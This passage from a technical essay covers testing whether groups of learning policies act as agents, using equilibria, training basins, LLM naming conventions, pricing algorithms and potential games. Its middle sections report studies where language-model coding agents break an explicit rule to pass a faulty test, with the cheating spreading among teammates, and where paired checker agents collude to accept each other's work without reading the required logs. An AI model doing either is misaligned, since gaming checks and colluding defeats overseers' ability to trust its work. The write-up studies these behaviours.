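This reasoning fails if the policies benefit from acting differently. For example, if they were rewarded only for taking different routes, each policy would gain less from taking A the more often the other took it.

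### A ban in the insurance market

Hammond and colleagues apply causal games to the UK home insurance market, where firms used low prices to attract new customers and charged more on renewal. The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, proposed making firms charge new and existing customers the same price. It expected fewer customers to switch, switchers to pay more, renewing customers to pay less, and customers to be better off on average.

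The model has two firms and a customer who already has a policy with one of them. Providing the policy costs a firm £206, and the customer values it at £296. 60% of customers start with the first firm. Savvy customers, who make up 72% of the total, switch if they would save more than the £38 cost of switching. The rest are inert and never switch. The firms know which firm each customer is with, but not which customers are savvy. The ban is a pre-policy intervention because the firms learn of it before setting their prices.

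Before the ban, each firm charges new customers £206 and its own customers £244. The difference is exactly the cost of switching, so savvy customers are indifferent. After the ban, the first firm charges everyone £288 and the second charges everyone £250. The first firm's savvy customers are again indifferent, but the second firm's have no reason to leave. Hammond and colleagues therefore report four possible outcomes before the ban and two after it:

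| Whose savvy customers switch | Share of all customers switching before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm's | 0% | 0% |
| The first firm's only | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| The second firm's only | 28.8% | not possible |
| Both firms' | 72% | not possible |

If the outcomes on each list are equally likely, average switching falls from 36% to 21.6%. Hammond and colleagues count this drop of 14.4 percentage points as confirming the regulator's first expectation, but the drop depends on that assumption. There are eight ways to pair an outcome before the ban with one after it. Switching falls in four of them, stays the same in two and rises in two. The change ranges from a fall of 72 points to a rise of 43.2 points.

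The findings about prices and welfare don't depend on how likely each equilibrium is. Renewing customers paid £244 before the ban and pay £250 or £288 after it, so they pay more in every reported outcome, contrary to the regulator's expectation. The average customer's benefit, after the price and any switching cost, is £52 in every outcome before the ban and £23.12 in every outcome after it, a loss of £28.88. (Calculating from the stated prices gives £23.20 and a loss of £28.80.) The firms charge more because they can earn more from customers who won't leave than from competing for those who might.

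They consider a second proposal, which combines the ban with lower switching costs. If switching is free, both firms charge £224 and the average customer gains £20.

However, the reported outcomes are not exact equilibria. Whenever savvy customers switch because prices are tied, their old firm could keep them by cutting its price by £1. After the ban, if the first firm's savvy customers stay when prices are tied, the second firm could win them with a £1 cut. The case is therefore more useful for illustrating how to compare sets than for forecasting the insurance market.

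It also illustrates a complication for testing agency. The firms' decision rules change in every pairing, but the ban forces some of this change, because their prices can no longer depend on whose customer someone is. The firms could have complied by charging everyone £206 or £244, so their choice of other prices is the evidence that they respond to incentives.

### Carrying actual play into the changed game

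The range from −72 to +43.2 applies if customers' behaviour before the ban is no guide to their behaviour afterwards. If each firm's savvy customers instead break ties the same way before and after the ban, switching cannot rise. It falls by 28.8 points if the second firm's savvy customers switch at a tie and stays the same if they don't, whatever the first firm's customers do. Knowing what the agents did before the change can therefore narrow the range a great deal, but the tester has to justify assuming that they will do the same afterwards.

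Hammond and colleagues discuss this problem for counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened in an observed case if something had been different. Under one of the two principles they describe, the simplicity principle, one solves the changed game from scratch and ignores which equilibrium the agents were playing. They use it for most of their paper, partly because it resembles existing practice for cyclic causal models.

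Bongers and colleagues answer counterfactual questions with a twin model, which has one copy of the equations for the actual world and another for the counterfactual world. The copies share their noise, which keeps them closely connected when the equations have only one solution. When there are several, the two copies can have different solutions. With Halpern's equations X = Y and Y = X, both variables might be 0 in the actual copy and 1 in the counterfactual copy, even if nobody has changed anything.

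The alternative is the closest possible world principle, which keeps as many of the agents' decision rules as the change allows. Hammond and colleagues give a procedure for working out which ones to keep:

1. Keep every decision rule that the change can't reach along the arrows of the relevance graph.
2. Sort the other rules into clusters, putting rules that depend on each other in a cycle into the same cluster. Start with a cluster that relies on no other.
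3. For each cluster in turn, compare the set of responses possible before the change with the set possible after it. If the sets are the same, keep the old rules. Otherwise, recompute them.

(The printed algorithm uses the altered payoffs on both sides of this comparison, so even the mouse would keep its old rule when the cheese moves. The steps here follow the accompanying explanation.)

The first step is valuable in large groups. Suppose ten separate pairs play the two-route game without randomising, and the payment for A falls for only one pair. Solving everything again gives 1,024 possible profiles, including many in which unaffected pairs have changed routes for no reason. The closest possible world principle keeps the other nine pairs on their original routes, so the tester only has to consider the affected pair.

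The procedure also works when policy 2 sees policy 1's route before choosing. Under subgame perfection, policy 2's only possible rule is "match", both before and after *a* falls from 3 to 1, so the procedure keeps that rule. Policy 1's only possible rule changes from "A" to "B", so the procedure recomputes policy 1's rule and predicts the move to B.

When the policies choose simultaneously, their rules form a single cluster. If the tester allows only rules without randomisation, the set of possible responses is the same before and after the change (both on A or both on B), so the procedure keeps the old rules and a pair on A stays on A. If the tester also allows randomisation, the sets differ, because the probability of A in the third equilibrium has changed from 2/5 to 2/3. The procedure then recomputes both rules, and the pair could end up at any of the three equilibria. The prediction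 for a pair that never randomised therefore depends on whether the tester includes an equilibrium that the pair was not playing.

The tester could avoid this oddity by checking only the profile that the pair was playing, and keeping it if it is still an equilibrium. A pair on A would then stay there when *a* falls to 1 and leave when it falls to −1. This might be a good prediction for policies that adapt separately and gradually. But it assumes that the pair won't move jointly from A to B at *a* = 1, as a single agent in control of both choices would, which is a problem if the tester wants to find out whether the pair can make such a move.

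If both policies are randomising at *a* = 3 and happen to take A in a particular episode, their decision rules don't determine whether both would have taken A in that episode under the randomising equilibrium for *a* = 1. Hammond and colleagues treat an agent's random draws under different decision rules as independent, so the probability is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. But each policy might instead draw a number between 0 and 1 and take A if it is below the required probability, which is 2/5 at *a* = 3 and 2/3 at *a* = 1. Any number below 2/5 is also below 2/3, so both policies would certainly have taken A. The mechanism-change test avoids this question if the tester compares decision rules over many episodes instead of asking how a single episode would have gone.

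The simplicity principle allows pairs to switch for no reason, so the tester can add a control in which a pair on A adapts again with the payment left at 3, using the same procedure as in the main run. If such pairs often end up on B, a move to B after the payment falls is little evidence that a pair responded to the fall.

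## Running the test on policies that learn

Whether policies that learn will stay on route A when the payment falls from 3 to 1 depends on where they start and how they update, not only on which equilibria exist. A tester can study this process of equilibrium selection by training many groups and recording where each one ends up.

### How learning picks a route

Suppose a large population of policies plays the two-route game in random pairs. The probability that a policy's partner takes A is then the share of the population on A, so A is the better choice when this share is above the same threshold as before, 2/(*a* + 2), which is 0.4 when *a* = 3 and about 0.67 when *a* = 1. If policies gradually move to whichever route earns more, a population that starts above this threshold ends up entirely on A, and one that starts below it ends up entirely on B. The set of starting points that lead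 to an equilibrium is called its basin of attraction.

If the tester starts each training run from a share drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, A wins 60% of runs before the change and 33% after it. But if the tester continues training a population that is already on A instead of restarting, the share is 1, which is above both thresholds, so the population stays on A when the payment falls and the tester sees no response.

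The equilibrium in which policies randomise lies exactly on the threshold. If the share of policies taking A rises slightly above it, A becomes the better route, and if the share falls slightly below it, B does, so learning moves the population further from the equilibrium. The tester can usually ignore that equilibrium for a population that learns this way.

The 60% and 33% figures depend on how the tester chooses the starting policies. If every population started with between 45% and 55% of its policies on A, all of them would reach A at the old payment and B at the new one. A tester should report how they chose the starting policies and use the same method before and after the change.

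Fresh training tests the training process, which Kenton and colleagues count as an agent even when the policy it produces is not one, whereas continued training tests the existing policies along with what they have already learnt. For a group already in use, continued training is usually closer to what would happen if its environment changed.

### Risk dominance and rare mistakes

In a symmetric game with two options, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its option is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to take either. Against such a partner, A is worth *a*/2 and B is worth 1, so A is risk-dominant when *a* is above 2 and B is risk-dominant when *a* is below 2.

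The risk-dominant route also has the higher reward here, because both policies get 0 if they choose different routes. Suppose instead that B gives a reward of 2 whatever the partner does. With *a* = 3, the policies would still do best if they all took A, but a policy should take A only if its partner's probability of taking A is above two thirds. Two thirds of randomly started populations would then end up on B. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone.

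Two papers from 1993 examined what happens when policies occasionally make mistakes: *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and *The Evolution of Conventions*, by H. Peyton Young. Both found that in games like the two-route game, when mistakes are rare enough, the population spends nearly all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run, because leaving that equilibrium takes more simultaneous mistakes than reaching it.

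For example, suppose ten policies are on A when the payment falls to 1. In each round, every policy takes the best route given the previous round's shares, but makes a mistake with probability 5%. The population tips to B once four policies err in the same round, because A's share falls to 0.6 and B becomes the best route. This takes about 970 rounds on average. Tipping back would take seven simultaneous mistakes, which happen about once in 12 million rounds. The population will therefore spend almost all its time on B.

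So a population on A eventually responds to the lower payment, but the wait can be very long. With 100 policies, at least 34 would have to make a mistake in the same round, which happens less than once in 10^18 rounds. Most reinforcement learning programs take some random actions to explore, and these serve as the mistakes. A tester who sees no movement in a large population has learnt little about what it would eventually do.

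### The effect of the learning method

The size of a basin depends on the learning method as well as the game. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of policies on a stag hunt from each point of a 21-by-21 grid of starting policies. With ordinary policy gradient, where each learner adjusts its policy to increase its own reward and treats the other learner as fixed, the pairs reached the cooperative equilibrium from 27.0% of the starting points. When the updates also took account of how each learner would influence the other's learning, the pairs reached it from 42.6%.

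In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, methods that accounted for the other learner reached cooperation in 32–37% of runs, compared with 8% for ordinary policy gradient. The game has several equilibria, and the starting point and the update rule affect which one the learners reach.

*Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) proves a similar effect for another family of learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A cooperative equilibrium attracts between 1/16 and 3/4 of the starting points, depending on the learning rate and how often players keep their old policy. In pricing games, *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) compares two ways of updating a learner's estimates. One typically leads to competitive prices, while the slower one used in earlier work leads to higher prices.

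If engineers change the payment and also switch to a faster training method, either change could have caused a different outcome. So the tester has to hold the learning method fixed, including the learning rate and the amount of exploration.

### Conventions among language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a game much like the population version of the two-route game. In each round, two of 24 copies of a language model each chose a name from a list of ten letters. They gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 otherwise. Each copy could see its last five interactions but did not know it belonged to a population.

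Every population settled on a single name, usually within 15 rounds per agent, and then kept using it. In up to 40 runs with each model, the name varied from run to run, though some names were more common than others. Since the rules were the same in every run, these results are good evidence of several equilibria.

A model's initial preferences did not reliably predict which name its population would choose. In games with two names, agents with no memory chose each about equally often, yet the populations favoured one of them. The imbalance appeared by an agent's third interaction, because the model reacted differently to histories that were identical except that the two names were swapped. A tester therefore can't work out a group's basins from one agent's first choice.

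Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn settled conventions by adding committed agents, which always used the other name. These agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the population to succeed, depending on the model and the name. One model's populations abandoned the weaker of the two names without any committed agents, so a convention on that name was not stable.

The experiment did not change the payoffs, so it was not a mechanism-change test. But adding committed agents could reveal a response to a payoff change that continued training does not show. In the two-route game, a population on A switches to B only if scripted policies that always take B make up more than 60% of the total at the old payment (*a* = 3), or more than a third at the new one (*a* = 1). With 45% scripted policies, the rest would stay on A at the old payment and switch to B at the new one, so the tester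 would see the payment affect a population that had seemed not to respond to it.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes a coordination game in which interaction could amplify, create or override the preferences of individual models, depending on group size. Above a critical size, the simulations followed deterministic predictions that show which starting conditions lead to which equilibrium. This is further evidence that a group can have several equilibria, and a reason not to predict a large group's response from a test on a small one.

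### Dependence on history without a second equilibrium

A group's past can influence its behaviour even if the game has only one equilibrium. The group might adapt slowly, or its members might treat the past as information about what is allowed. To show that there are several equilibria, a tester needs evidence that different patterns of behaviour can each sustain themselves under the same conditions.

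In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how cheating spreads among language-model agents that write code. Each programming problem came with one faulty test, which an agent could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

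The effect carried over to new tasks. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if their first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The weights were fixed throughout, and most of the effect depended on having the earlier conversation in context.

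Vaid also placed one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. On one problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Where honest agents posted no warnings, the overall cheating rate rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds and was still rising when the experiment ended. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

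These experiments show strong dependence on history, but they don't show that several equilibria exist. No network settled at a high rate of cheating, and the agents had no stated reward for acting like their neighbours. The record also gave agents information, since an accepted cheat showed them code that worked and suggested that the rule would not be enforced. A single sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 agents to cheat even when they worked alone. If a tester changes the payoffs but leaves old records in place, agents may keep acting on information about the old payoffs.

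In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) changed an incentive and compared agents with and without a history. Two language-model agents checked each other's work under a rule that they could accept it only after reading the complete log. The logs were always too large for the channel between them, so the agents could comply only by rejecting the work. But each agent earned 10 points for a verdict that matched the true quality of the other's work, and this reward usually favoured accepting.

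Cahyono saved each pair's history once both agents had accepted in two episodes, then continued copies of it under different conditions, using 15 histories for each of three models. After a notice that rewards had stopped, both agents still accepted in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes, depending on the model. Both agents accepted in 0% of episodes when Cahyono had wiped their memories, or when they had never received a reward.

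Two further results count against calling this a second equilibrium, though it looks like one. First, when Cahyono replaced one member of a pair with a fresh agent after the reward stopped, the newcomer never accepted, yet the remaining agent still did so in 56–99% of its verdicts. Its behaviour therefore did not depend on having a partner who did the same. Second, for at least one model, the memory of past rewards sustained the practice. That model stopped accepting as the rewarded episodes dropped out of its memory, even though the pair had gone on accepting for a while without reward. Across five pairs with the full history in memory, both agents accepted in 72% of episodes throughout. With only the last five episodes in memory, the rate was 24% over the first five episodes after the reward stopped and 0% over the next five.

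The same agents adapted readily to other changes. When the channel could carry complete logs and one agent's work was faulty, the other agent accepted that work in only 2 of 135 cases. A tester whose only change was to stop the reward might have concluded that these agents could not adapt.

Cahyono also tried a penalty of 10 points for each acceptance without the log, while the reward continued. When the penalty was not explained, the rates of joint acceptance were 66%, 100% and 98%, compared with 83%, 100% and 100% without the penalty. However, the incentive to change was small. If the other agent's work is correct with probability *c*, accepting is worth 10*c* − 10 and rejecting is worth 10(1 − *c*), so rejecting is better by 20(1 − *c*). At *c* = 0.95, the advantage is only one point per verdict. A larger penalty would have better tested whether the agents respond to payoffs.

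### Pricing algorithms in a changed market

In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) trained pairs of pricing programs and then moved them to new markets. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-term value of each action in each situation. The study's profit index is 0 at the one-shot Nash equilibrium and 1 if the firms maximise their joint profit. In training, the pairs scored between 0.70 and 0.87.

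When the researchers froze the policies and gave each one a rival whose costs differed from its training partner's, the index fell by 72% on average. But the index also collapsed when the new rival had the same costs and came from a training run that differed only in its random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. An unfamiliar rival was therefore enough to cause a collapse, which a tester without this control could have mistaken for a response to the costs. When the policies resumed learning, they slowly recovered fairly high profits.

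Two frozen policies could also end up at different prices depending on where they started. In one pair, some starting prices led to the high prices seen in training, and others to different stable prices or to cycles. The outcome therefore depends on history, but this does not show that there are several equilibria, because two fixed policies can settle at prices where one firm would gain by changing its policy.

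Tadigotla (2026), in *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?*, reduced the firms' costs during the test itself. For each of 16 conditions, Tadigotla trained 60 pairs of Q-learning programs, using the same 60 seeds each time. Costs stayed constant in some conditions. In one condition where they fell, the two firms cut their prices by 56% and 44% of the cost reduction.

The programs could make these price cuts without changing their decision rules. They could observe whether costs were high or low, and had trained with both. Each policy Tadigotla froze therefore contained prices for both situations, much as policy 2 follows the rule "match" whichever route it sees. To test whether the rule itself adapts, a tester would have to leave learning on or compare programs trained with different cost patterns.

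The study provides no evidence of several equilibria either. The one-shot pricing game had a single equilibrium without randomisation at each cost level, and every test started from the same prices.

### A test protocol

For the population version of the two-route game, a tester could combine fresh and continued training as follows:

1. Train many populations at *a* = 3, each with a different seed, and save those that settle on A. Save the policies' memories and the state of the training program as well as their weights.
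2. Continue copies of each saved population with the payment at 3, 1 and −1. The copy at 3 is the unchanged control.
3. Train fresh populations at *a* = 3 and *a* = 1, using the same set of starting points for both.
4. Once the copies at −1 have settled, return the payment for A to 3. When they have settled again, lower the payment for B from 2 to −1.

The payment of −1 matters because it removes the old equilibrium. Populations that gradually move to the better route should then give the following results, while policies that ignore payments should be unaffected by them:

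| Start | Payments | Policies that move to the better route | Policies that ignore payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| On A | A stays at 3 | stay on A | stay on A |
| On A | A falls to 1 | stay on A | stay on A |
| On A | A falls to −1 | move to B | stay on A |
| Same copies | A returns to 3 | stay where they are, on B | stay on A |
| Same copies | B falls to −1 | return to A | stay on A |
| Fresh | A pays 3 | A wins 60% | same share at either payment |
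| Fresh | A pays 1 | A wins 33% | same share at either payment |

Reversing the first change does not bring the population back to A, because B remains an equilibrium when the payment for A returns to 3. The tester also has to make B unattractive. If the populations switch between A and B whenever the tester removes the equilibrium they are in, drift is an unlikely explanation.

Reversing the change can also reveal a slow learner. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics of Network Vaccination and Hysteresis* (2025) reports that Q-learners lagged as the cost of vaccination varied, so their behaviour depended on the direction of the change. This effect, called hysteresis, appeared only when exploration was low, and the paper attributes it to inertia in learning. If the tester holds each payment fixed for long enough, a slow learner should catch up, but a population at a second equilibrium will stay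 there.

Exploration also changes the payments at which a population switches. If each policy picks a route at random 20% of the time, a population on A leaves when *a* falls below 0.22, and one on B leaves only when *a* rises above 18. With 50% exploration, these thresholds become 0.67 and 6. The tester should therefore use the same amount of exploration in every copy. Training programs often reduce exploration and the learning rate over time, so the tester may need to raise both again when continuing a saved run. Otherwise, the policies may stay on A because they can no longer learn.

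A single run in each condition provides little evidence. Two fresh runs at *a* = 3 end on different routes 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), even though the payment is the same. In half of those cases, or 24% of all pairs, the first run ends on A and the second on B, which looks like a response to a lower payment. When the payment does fall to 1 for the second run, this pattern appears only 40% of the time.

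To tell 60% from 33% with a 5% significance level and 80% power, the tester needs about 54 fresh runs per condition. Power is the probability of detecting a difference that really exists. With ten runs per condition, the power is only about 20%. There are two ways to reduce the number needed:

- Use each starting point at both payments. If the starting point fully determines the outcome, about 27% of them lead to A at the old payment and B at the new one, and none do the reverse. Six such switches are significant at the 5% level, and 29 starting points give at least six with a probability of about 80%.
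- Start every population with about half its policies on A. All of them should then reach A at *a* = 3 and B at *a* = 1, so four runs per condition are enough for a significant result.

For claims about populations, the number of populations matters more than the number of policies. Vaid's network experiment had 9,167 agents but only 12 networks, and agents in the same network influenced each other, so they were not independent observations. Tadigotla analysed whole runs instead of treating 1.92 million individual moments as independent.

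The unchanged control also needs enough populations. If none of 20 leaves A, the true rate of leaving without the change could still be as high as 14%, so a few departures among the changed populations would be weak evidence that the change caused them.

Running the test on untrained policies can also show how much of a result depends on learning. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) tests whether trained pricing programs return to their old prices after someone forces one of them to deviate. It reports that they did so in 99.2% of trials, and that programs with random value tables did so in 70.4%. Most of the apparent evidence that the trained programs had learnt to punish deviations was therefore present without any learning.

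The tester also needs to choose a convergence check before seeing the results. Eschenbaum and colleagues stopped a run once neither program had changed its preferred action for 100,000 consecutive periods, or after a billion periods. Over 99% of runs converged, taking more than two million periods on average. Language models can adapt much faster, but not all do. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), the best models recovered within about 15 rounds after half their customers changed preferences, while the worst were still doing at least 20% worse at the end. Some of the fastest early learners were among the worst at adapting. A tester therefore can't predict how long a policy will need after a change from how long it took to learn the original game.

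### Whether mechanisms can be measured

In the online discussion of Kenton and colleagues' paper, Roman Leventov argued that some mechanisms are the modeller's invention. He thinks the modeller could assume anything about a mechanism if nobody can set it directly and the only evidence about it comes from the variable it governs. For example, the mouse sees where the cheese is on each occasion, but never sees the probability *q*. Leventov thinks the graph should represent the mouse's beliefs about the cheese, with arrows from what it has seen to what it believes.

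Kenton and colleagues avoid this problem by defining both how a mechanism is set and how it is measured in terms of repeated trials, like the mouse's long series of episodes. An exact measurement would need infinitely many episodes, but 400 independent ones are enough to estimate a policy's probability of taking A with a standard error of at most 0.025.

This reply works well for the two-route game because the tester controls the payments and can count how often each policy takes A. It is less helpful for a mechanism that nobody can hold fixed, such as how the users of a large website react to recommendations. A tester who can only observe those reactions should present the mechanism as an assumption of the model.

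When there are several equilibria, the payments alone do not determine the decision rules. At *a* = 1, repeated trials may give "always A" for a population that started on A and "always B" for one that started elsewhere. Both measurements are correct, so the tester has to report the starting point as well as the payments.

Leventov also objected to treating mechanisms as fixed within an episode, because an agent that can reflect may change its policy after a single event. Other agents may anticipate this change and act accordingly. A language model that remembers earlier rounds could well behave this way. The tester can count the remembered events among the policy's observations, as with a message in a prompt. "Take A until it yields less than 2, then take B" is then a single rule, even though the policy switches to B immediately. This approach requires more data, because each history may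 occur only rarely.

### Policies that never settle

The repeated-trials method assumes that learning converges, but it may not. Suppose two policies in the two-route game each take the best route given what the other did last time. If policy 1 starts on A and policy 2 starts on B, they swap routes every round forever and earn nothing. Reducing the payment *a* from 3 to 1 has no visible effect on this pattern.

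In a fixed environment, deterministic policies with limited memory must eventually repeat a situation and then go round the same cycle. In Tadigotla's experiment, the policies were frozen, but prices were still changing late in the test in 882 of 960 runs. The study did not establish whether the value tables had converged in training. Changing prices do not settle this, since fully trained policies can cycle, and steady prices would not settle it either.

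A tester should avoid comparing learning policies at a single moment. In matching pennies, for example, two policies that always respond to the opponent's whole past record may keep switching between heads and tails, but Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that their long-run frequencies approach the equilibrium of one half each. Snapshots taken before and after a change could therefore differ even if the change had no effect.

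The tester should fix a time limit in advance, keep every run in the analysis, and compare average behaviour over long periods with the unchanged control. If the averages differ reliably, the policies respond to the change, but the tester can't describe the result as a move from one equilibrium to another. The tester should also look for changes in any cycle, such as its length or order, because two different cycles can have the same average.

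A large enough change can still produce a clear result. If the payment for A falls to −1, B is the better route whatever the other policy did last time. The two policies that kept swapping routes will then both take B in the next round and stay there.

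## Deciding whether the group has one decision rule

When the payment for A falls to −1, two best-responding policies both move to B, and a single agent controlling both would do the same. The move therefore shows that something in the pair responds to payments, but not whether the pair counts as one agent. That depends on whether a single rule describes what the group does, whether the environment determines this rule, and whether the rule serves an objective of the group. A group can meet some of these conditions and not others.

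### Writing down a collective rule

A collective decision rule treats the group as if it were one agent. It gives the probability of each joint choice *d*, given everything the members observe, *o*:

π(d | o)

In a settled run, a tester can always find a collective decision rule by counting how often each joint choice follows each combination of observations. If two policies choose separately, the collective rule is the product of their individual rules, π₁(d₁ | o₁) × π₂(d₂ | o₂). A pair that always takes A has the rule "both take A". Two rocks also have a collective rule, so having one is not evidence of agency. The counts cover only situations that occur, so the tester may have to force unused choices to learn the rest of the rule, as in the sequential game.

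A single agent can follow some rules that separate policies can't. For example, it could toss one coin and send both policies to A or both to B. Two policies that each tossed their own coin would choose different routes half the time. To follow the one-coin rule, they would have to share a signal, communicate or see each other's choices.

The environment may not determine which collective rule the group follows. At *a* = 1, the group could follow "both take A" or "both take B", depending on the starting point and the learning method. A frozen pair has only one rule, which is "both take A" at every payment. But that rule serves no objective, except trivial ones that give every outcome the same value.

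### Averages over runs

Averaging over many training runs does not give a single rule that describes how the policies behave together. In fresh training at *a* = 3, 60% of populations settle on A and 40% on B, so a policy picked at random from these runs takes A with probability 0.6. Two policies that each took A independently with that probability would choose different routes 48% of the time and receive an average payment of 0.36 × 3 + 0.16 × 2 = 1.4 each. In the settled runs, the policies always choose the same route, and the average payment is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6.

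Averaging the joint choices instead gives the rule "both take A with probability 0.6, and both take B with probability 0.4". This rule gives the correct average payment, but it implies that a group changes route between consecutive episodes 48% of the time, whereas a settled group stays on its route. The tester should report two rules, "both take A" and "both take B", and the share of runs that follow each.

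The averages can also look like one agent's response when no single agent would respond that way. When the payment falls to 1, the share of runs on A drops from 60% to 33%, as if one agent had come to prefer A less. A single agent maximising the joint payment would switch to B in every run.

### Members and groups that respond differently

A group may not respond to a change even if its members are responsive, like the pair that stays on A when *a* falls to 1 although a planner in charge of both would move them to B. A group can also adapt when none of its members does. Suppose an operator runs a large population of frozen policies, half of which always take A and half B. Every week, the operator multiplies each type's share by its average earnings, then rescales the shares to total 100%. At *a* = 3, the share on A goes from 50% to 60%, 77% and 94% over three weeks. At *a* = 1, it goes from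 50% to 33%, 11% and less than 1%. The population responds to the payment although every policy keeps its decision rule, because the operator's procedure adjusts the shares. The agent here is therefore the population together with that procedure, much like a thermostat together with its designers.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if its members' decision rules never respond to any other mechanism, provided that the description of the group keeps different observations distinct. The operator's population is consistent with this result because the shares respond to the payment.

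The proof also requires the description of the group to include everything the members observe, though the result doesn't state this condition. Suppose two frozen language models read on a notice which route pays more, and always take that route. Their rule, "follow the notice", never changes. If the tester's description leaves out the notice, the pair appears to change its rule whenever the payments change. A tester should therefore list the members' observations before concluding that a group of frozen policies can't be an agent.

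### Teams with a shared payoff

Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972) studies groups whose members have different information but the same payoff. A team optimum is the best joint policy available, given what each member can observe. A person-by-person optimum is a joint policy that no member can improve by changing only its own rule, which makes it a Nash equilibrium of the shared-payoff game. Every team optimum is also a person-by-person optimum, but a person-by-person optimum need not be a team optimum. At *a* = 1, for example, both members taking A is a person-by-person optimum, but the only team optimum is both taking B.

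The two coincide in some teams. Radner showed in 1962 that, under some technical conditions, every person-by-person optimum is a team optimum if the payoff is smooth and concave in the members' choices. Roughly, this means that the payoff has no separate peaks. For example, suppose two policies choose effort levels *x* and *y* and share the payoff

θ(x + y) − x² − y² + xy.

Policy 1's best effort is (θ + *y*)/2, and policy 2's is (θ + *x*)/2, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose θ. If θ falls from 3 to 1 and both policies keep adjusting to each other, their efforts go from 3 to 2, then 1.5, then 1.25, approaching 1. A planner would also choose 1 for both. The tester can therefore predict where this team will settle by treating it as one agent, even though it has no central controller.

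A shared payoff also leads to a team optimum when the relevance graph of the members' decision rules has no cycles. Steffen Lauritzen and Dennis Nilsson proved in 2001 that, in this case, optimising the rules one at a time in the right order gives the best joint policy. The pair therefore reaches the better route when policy 2 can see policy 1's choice and both choose well in every situation.

### Potential games

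Members with different payoffs can also adapt as if they had one objective. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley's *Potential Games* (1996) describes games that have a potential, a single function Φ of everyone's choices. Whenever one agent changes its choice, the change in its own payoff equals the change in Φ:

u_i(d′_i, d_−i) − u_i(d_i, d_−i) = Φ(d′_i, d_−i) − Φ(d_i, d_−i).

If agents in a finite potential game change their choices one at a time, and only when they gain, then Φ rises at every step and the process must end at an equilibrium. (When agents move simultaneously, they can still cycle, like the two policies that kept swapping routes.)

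The potential need not measure anything the members want. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 1, and a player who defects against a defector gains 3. Setting Φ to 0 for mutual cooperation gives these values:

| | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's and Bob's total payoff | −2 | −5 | −4 |
| Potential Φ | 0 | 1 | 4 |

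Alice and Bob move towards the highest potential, Φ, and end up with a lower total than they started with. A tester could predict their behaviour by treating the pair as one agent that maximises Φ, but this would not show that the pair serves its members' interests.

When the policies share a payoff, that payoff is a potential. In the two-route game at *a* = 1, Φ is 1 when both policies take A, 2 when both take B, and 0 when they differ. If both take A and only one can switch at a time, the first switch to B lowers Φ to 0, so the pair stays at a local optimum.

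A single training program can get stuck in the same way. If the policies take A with probabilities r₁ and r₂, their expected payment is *a*r₁r₂ + 2(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂). A program that follows the gradient of this payment changes r₁ in proportion to (*a* + 2)r₂ − 2, which is policy 1's gain from choosing A instead of B. So one program that trains both policies on the shared payment makes the same updates as two separate gradient learners. If the pair stays on A at *a* = 1, the tester can rule out a planner that compares all joint options, but not a single program that improves gradually.

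Not every game has a potential. To check a game with two players and two options each, the tester can cycle through the four joint choices, changing one player's choice at a time, and add up each change's gain to the player who made it. The total is zero if the game has a potential. In the two-route game, it is −*a* + 2 − 2 + *a* = 0. In matching pennies with a stake of 1, the total is 8 in the direction where every change benefits the player making it, so the players' adaptation does not climb a potential.

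### Grouping decisions by terminal edges

The search procedure of Kenton and colleagues sorts decisions into agents by what each decision responds to for its own sake. An arrow from one mechanism to a decision rule is called a terminal edge if it passes two checks:

1. The decision rule still responds to the mechanism when nothing further downstream depends on the variable that the mechanism governs.
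2. The decision rule stops responding when the decision itself no longer affects anything.

In the mouse example, the edge from the cheese distribution is terminal, but the edge from the ice fails the first check because the mouse's position is only a means to getting the cheese. The procedure classifies a variable as a decision if a terminal edge leads into its mechanism, and as a utility if one leads out of it. It then assigns decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges to the same agent.

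In the two-route game, each policy has its own payment variable, so there are two unconnected terminal edges and the procedure finds two agents. If the tester instead records the payment as one shared variable, terminal edges connect it to both decisions and the procedure finds one agent, even though the policies behave the same way.

A tester who can change each policy's payments separately can check whether policy 1 maximizes the pair's combined payment or only its own. Suppose *a* = 1 and a script makes policy 2 take each route half the time. Policy 1 averages 0.5 on A and 1 on B, so it takes B. The tester then raises only policy 2's payment for both taking A, from 1 to 5, and makes sure policy 1 can learn of the change. Policy 1's own average payments stay the same, but the pair's combined payment now averages 0.5 × (1 + 5) = 3 if policy 1 takes A and 0.5 × (2 + 2) = 2 if it takes B.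 Policy 1 will switch to A if it maximizes the combined payment and stay on B if it maximizes only its own.

### One agent at a coarser level

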